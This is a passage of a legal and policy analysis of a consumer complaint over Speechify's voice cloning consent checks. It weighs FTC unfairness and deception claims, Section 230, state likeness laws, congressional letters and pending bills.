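A business practice is unfair under Section 5 if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The business need not have intended harm. The students apply this test to Speechify's tick box and email-only sign-up.

The injuries they describe are fraud, distress and damage to reputation, and they say anyone with five seconds of recorded speech is at risk. But they name no one who lost money to a Speechify clone. Section 5 accepts likely injury, so a case could proceed without a named victim. A regulator could also look for victims by demanding the abuse reports Speechify has received, which outsiders cannot see.

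The students' argument that people cannot avoid the injury is stronger. Someone whose voice a stranger clones may never have heard of Speechify and has no account through which to refuse. A grandparent who gets a call in a grandchild's cloned voice could in principle hang up and ring the grandchild, but scammers invent emergencies to keep people from doing that.

On costs and benefits, the students say Speechify could have asked speakers to confirm their consent by live audio or video, or from their own accounts. Speechify has since adopted a stricter check on its API, which strengthens this argument because the company would struggle to claim that such a check is impractical in Studio.

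Identity checks are harder to justify. The students want them when a customer opens an account, which would include people who only want documents read aloud. A dyslexic user might have to submit an identity document to use a reading app, and Speechify would hold more personal data that could leak. Checking identity only when a customer clones a voice would affect far fewer people.

### The deception claim

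Deception also has three elements. A company must say, omit or do something that is likely to mislead customers. The customers' interpretation must be reasonable, and what the company said, omitted or did must be material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

The students argue that the tick box and the script in Studio both misled customers into thinking that Speechify was checking consent. The script is the better example, because Studio asked customers to read a particular text and then accepted any recording. The tick box is less misleading, because asking customers to declare that they have permission shows them that the company is relying on their word.

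Whether either was material is also doubtful. The students reason that customers would trust Speechify less if they knew how little it checked, but they offer no survey or customer testimony. Someone cloning their own voice may not care how the company treats other customers. The people with most reason to care, those whose voices strangers clone, never saw the screens.

Speechify's explicit statements may be easier to challenge. Its terms prohibit deceptive clones made without the speaker's explicit consent, yet it advertised an Obama voice for pranks. Its assurance to programmers that it clones voices only with permission could also be challenged, though the students don't cite it. The students point out that Speechify requires businesses using its API, but not individual customers, to tell listeners that a voice is synthetic. They take this as evidence that the company understood the risk.

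Two of the other charges have little to do with consent. The students say customers would mistake Speechify's paywalls for safeguards, but the complaint describes the limit on free downloads as a way to make money. They also say that Studio does not tell customers before they buy that subscriptions are nonrefundable. That charge may be the easiest to prove, since customers lose the money directly and no scammer is involved.

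### Responsibility for what customers do

When a voice cloned with Speechify is used in a phone scam against someone's grandparents, the customer supplies the recording, falsely declares that the speaker consented, writes the script and places the call. It is therefore natural to ask why Speechify should be held responsible for the fraud.

In his answer to the Senate, Brookman cited QChex, a website that let customers create checks drawn on any bank account number. QChex did not take reasonable steps to confirm that customers controlled the accounts, and fraudsters used it to draw checks on other people's accounts. The FTC sued under Section 5 and permanently halted the business in 2009. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 2010, rejecting the defense that only the fraudsters had caused the harm. Brookman also cited nearly a hundred cases since 2005 in which the FTC held companies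 responsible for failing to protect personal data from attackers.

Speechify's case closely parallels that of QChex, since both companies let customers use something that belonged to someone else without checking for permission. But the FTC could show large-scale fraud through QChex, while the evidence against Speechify so far consists of tests by researchers and students.

Section 5 requires only measures that cost less than the harm they would prevent, and the duty grows with the likelihood that people will use a product for harm. Brookman does not argue that companies should be liable for every misuse of their products. He puts the companies' voice cloning products in the most dangerous category, those with "limited positive use cases", which is hard to reconcile with the many legitimate uses he acknowledges in the same testimony.

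Stricter checks would require most of those legitimate users to spend a minute reading a phrase aloud, a minor inconvenience compared with having $5,000 stolen. People who can no longer speak could not do this, so a law would need an exception for them, such as review by the company's staff.

### The Section 230 dispute

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why people defamed in a Facebook post generally cannot sue Facebook. The protection does not cover content that the service helped create or develop, even in part.

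The students argue that Speechify makes the audio, because its model produces a recording that did not exist before. Speechify could reply that the customer chose the voice and the words, and that its software only followed instructions.

The students rely on three decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states:

- In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flatmate-finding site made users state discriminatory housing preferences through menus. The court held that a site loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal.
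- In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), an aspiring model sued a networking site for failing to warn her that rapists were using it to find victims. The court allowed the claim because it concerned the company's own silence.
- In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents of young men killed in a high-speed crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The court allowed the claim because it concerned the design of the product.

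None of the three concerned voice cloning or other generative AI, and they do not bind federal courts in Pennsylvania or Tennessee, two of the three states whose laws the students invoke.

*Roommates.com* could help either side. The court distinguished the site's menus from neutral tools that people use illegally, and Speechify would say that a text box is about as neutral as a tool can be. But a demand for bail money is fraudulent largely because the caller is not the grandchild, and Speechify's model generates the voice that conveys this false identity. On that reasoning, the company unknowingly contributes to what makes the call illegal.

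The students also cite two exceptions in Section 230, but neither settles the matter. One preserves federal criminal law, which does not help a civil consumer protection case. The other lets states enforce laws consistent with Section 230, and the dispute is over whether these claims are consistent with it.

Section 230 matters less to the deception claims because Speechify wrote its own advertisements and designed its own script screen, and it cannot attribute either to a customer.

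### The state laws

The complaint has an appendix for each of three states with newer laws on synthetic likenesses.

| Law | Conduct it covers | Knowledge or intent required |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Making a person's voice available to the public without authorization | Knowing that the use is unauthorized |
| Pennsylvania's digital forgery law | Creating and distributing a computer-generated likeness, including a voice, without the person's consent | Intent to defraud or injure, with heavier penalties for fraud or theft |
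| Washington's House Bill 1205 | Distributing a forged likeness that would deceive a reasonable person | Intent to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate, or another unlawful purpose |

Tennessee's law protects everyone, not only celebrities, and mainly gives people a right to sue. Liability depends on what the company knew. The law therefore applies fairly well to the "Barack Obama voice simulator", because Speechify itself offered that voice and must have known whether it had a license. It applies less well to customers' clones, because a customer who ticks the consent box tells Speechify that the speaker has agreed, and the company can then say it did not know otherwise. Self-attestation may thus protect Speechify from liability without protecting the speaker.

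The ELVIS Act also covers makers of software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorization, but the students do not use this clause. Speechify would answer that most of its customers clone voices with permission, and the students have no figures to contradict this.

Pennsylvania and Washington treat forgery as a crime, and the intent requirement is a serious obstacle in both. The students argue that Speechify facilitated fraud when Studio read a scam script aloud. In a real scam, though, the customer would be the one intending to defraud. The Obama voice is also a weak example, since a product advertised as a simulator is not presented as a genuine recording. Washington's law also exempts the kind of online services that Section 230 protects, so a case there would again raise the argument over who creates the audio.

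### Testimony, a petition and letters from a senator

Brookman testified for Consumer Reports before a Senate subcommittee on May 21, 2025, about ten weeks after the organization published its study. He said the FTC could already act under Section 5 but lacked the means to do much. The agency had 1,221 employees, down from 1,746 in 1979. It cannot fine companies for most first violations of Section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away its main way of recovering victims' money. A successful case against a voice cloning company might therefore produce little more than an order to change its practices, though that order could require a consent check.

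Brookman asked Congress to give the FTC more staff and stronger powers, and to set clearer duties for companies that make AI tools. Brookman also opposed a House proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, which the Senate rejected that July.

Consumer Reports then delivered a petition to the FTC with more than 75,000 signatures. Its announcement, *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, is undated but mentions the impersonation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio, which the press reported in July 2025. The petition therefore probably dates from the second half of 2025. It asked the FTC to investigate voice cloning companies under Section 5 and to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals. Consumer Reports also called on state attorneys general to investigate.

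ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED, which makes video editing software, received letters from Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, on April 16, 2026. She wrote on the letterhead of Congress's Joint Economic Committee and signed alone as its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The committee's Republican chairman and vice chairman received copies. The letters were requests and did not come with a subpoena.

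The Joint Economic Committee (2026) published Hassan's letter to Speechify with the others. It is addressed to Cliff Weitzman and contains ten numbered questions. Hassan asked how Speechify verifies consent and whether it requires a live recording or a unique script. Hassan also asked how many attempts at unauthorized cloning the company has detected, and how many of those it caught only after the clone existed. Answers would supply much of the evidence the complaint lacks.

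Hassan also criticized a Speechify blog post on describing voices. The post associated breathy voices with "intimacy", and Hassan objected that romance scammers could use such voices. A consent check would not help in that case, since a scammer can use a voice that belongs to no real person.

No formal answers to the letters appear to be public. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) reports that ElevenLabs again pointed to its block on cloning public figures and said that both software and people look for violations. Speechify, Lovo and VEED did not immediately respond to Axios. When Marketplace asked Hassan in November what the private sector was doing, the senator called its record "spotty" and discussed banks and social media platforms, but not the voice cloning companies (*Could federal agencies and private firms do more to prevent scams?*, 2026).

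### The FTC's retreat from toolmakers

Consumer Reports wanted the FTC to revive an early 2024 proposal to extend its newly adopted rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies to cover individuals. The FTC's proposal, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), would also have made companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, impersonators would use.

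That second part could have reached a voice cloning service with weak checks, but the FTC decided in a later notice not to proceed with it "at this time" and planned a hearing only on the rest. The petition's request that the FTC "recommence" work implies that the rest had also stalled. Even if the FTC finished the remaining part, the rule would apply to a scammer who impersonates a grandchild but not to the company that supplied the voice.

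The FTC moved further from such cases in December 2025, when it withdrew its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. In 2024 the FTC had accused Rytr of providing the means for fraud because one of the tool's features wrote detailed product reviews from very little input. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. According to *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged that the feature's likely only use was to produce fake reviews. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the feature.

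Two Republican commissioners dissented from the FTC's Rytr order, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed the agency to review its past orders. Mondaq, which republishes articles by law firms, reports that the commissioners voted 2–0 to set the order aside. They concluded that the facts alleged did not show a violation of Section 5 and that the order unduly burdened innovation. Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, objected to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner", according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

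Another law firm's note, Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025), describes the decision as an effort to rule out cases that depend mainly on speculative misuse by customers. This weakens the unfairness claim against Speechify, because voice cloning has more obvious legitimate uses than a generator of product reviews, and the students, like the FTC in the Rytr case, rely on what customers could do.

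A regulator could distinguish Speechify from Rytr because the Rytr order banned a whole service, while a consent check would leave Speechify free to sell cloning. The decision also does not prevent the FTC from acting on a company's false statements or on documented fraud. It does not bind state attorneys general or the courts, which upheld the QChex case. A December 2025 executive order sought to override state AI laws, but a president cannot repeal a state's consumer protection statute by order.

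Two days after the complaint's release, Winters (2026), who worked on it for the Consumer Federation of America, told a Senate committee that the executive branch was "unwilling to hold technology companies accountable regardless of their conduct". The states therefore seem more likely to act on the complaint. Regulators usually investigate in confidence, so they could be investigating Speechify without the public knowing.

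### Bills in Congress

The NO FAKES Act would prohibit digital replicas of people without their permission and require platforms to remove them when notified. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill on June 18, 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The removal requirement would help with fake videos that stay on a website, but not with scam calls, which end before anyone can report them.

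Brookman supported the aims of the 2025 version but criticized it for exempting toolmakers from responsibility in all but the narrowest circumstances. That version would also have overridden many state laws. If those provisions survive, the act could reduce the legal risks for a company like Speechify, since claims under laws such as Tennessee's might no longer be available.

In March 2026, senators from both parties introduced the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which targets scammers. Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* reports that the bill would make it a crime to defraud someone with a digital impersonation, punishable by up to three years in prison. It would also cover offenders abroad and let the FTC bring civil cases. Fraud is already illegal, so the bill would mainly make cases easier to bring when investigators can find the scammer.

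Neither bill, as these accounts describe it, would require a voice cloning service to verify consent. The fraud bill comes closest, because it would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology convene a working group and publish best practices, with yearly updates, for preventing and tracing digital impersonation. These practices could include a consent phrase and speaker matching. Companies would not have to follow them, but a regulator could cite them as evidence that a service relying only on a tick box had ignored a reasonable precaution.
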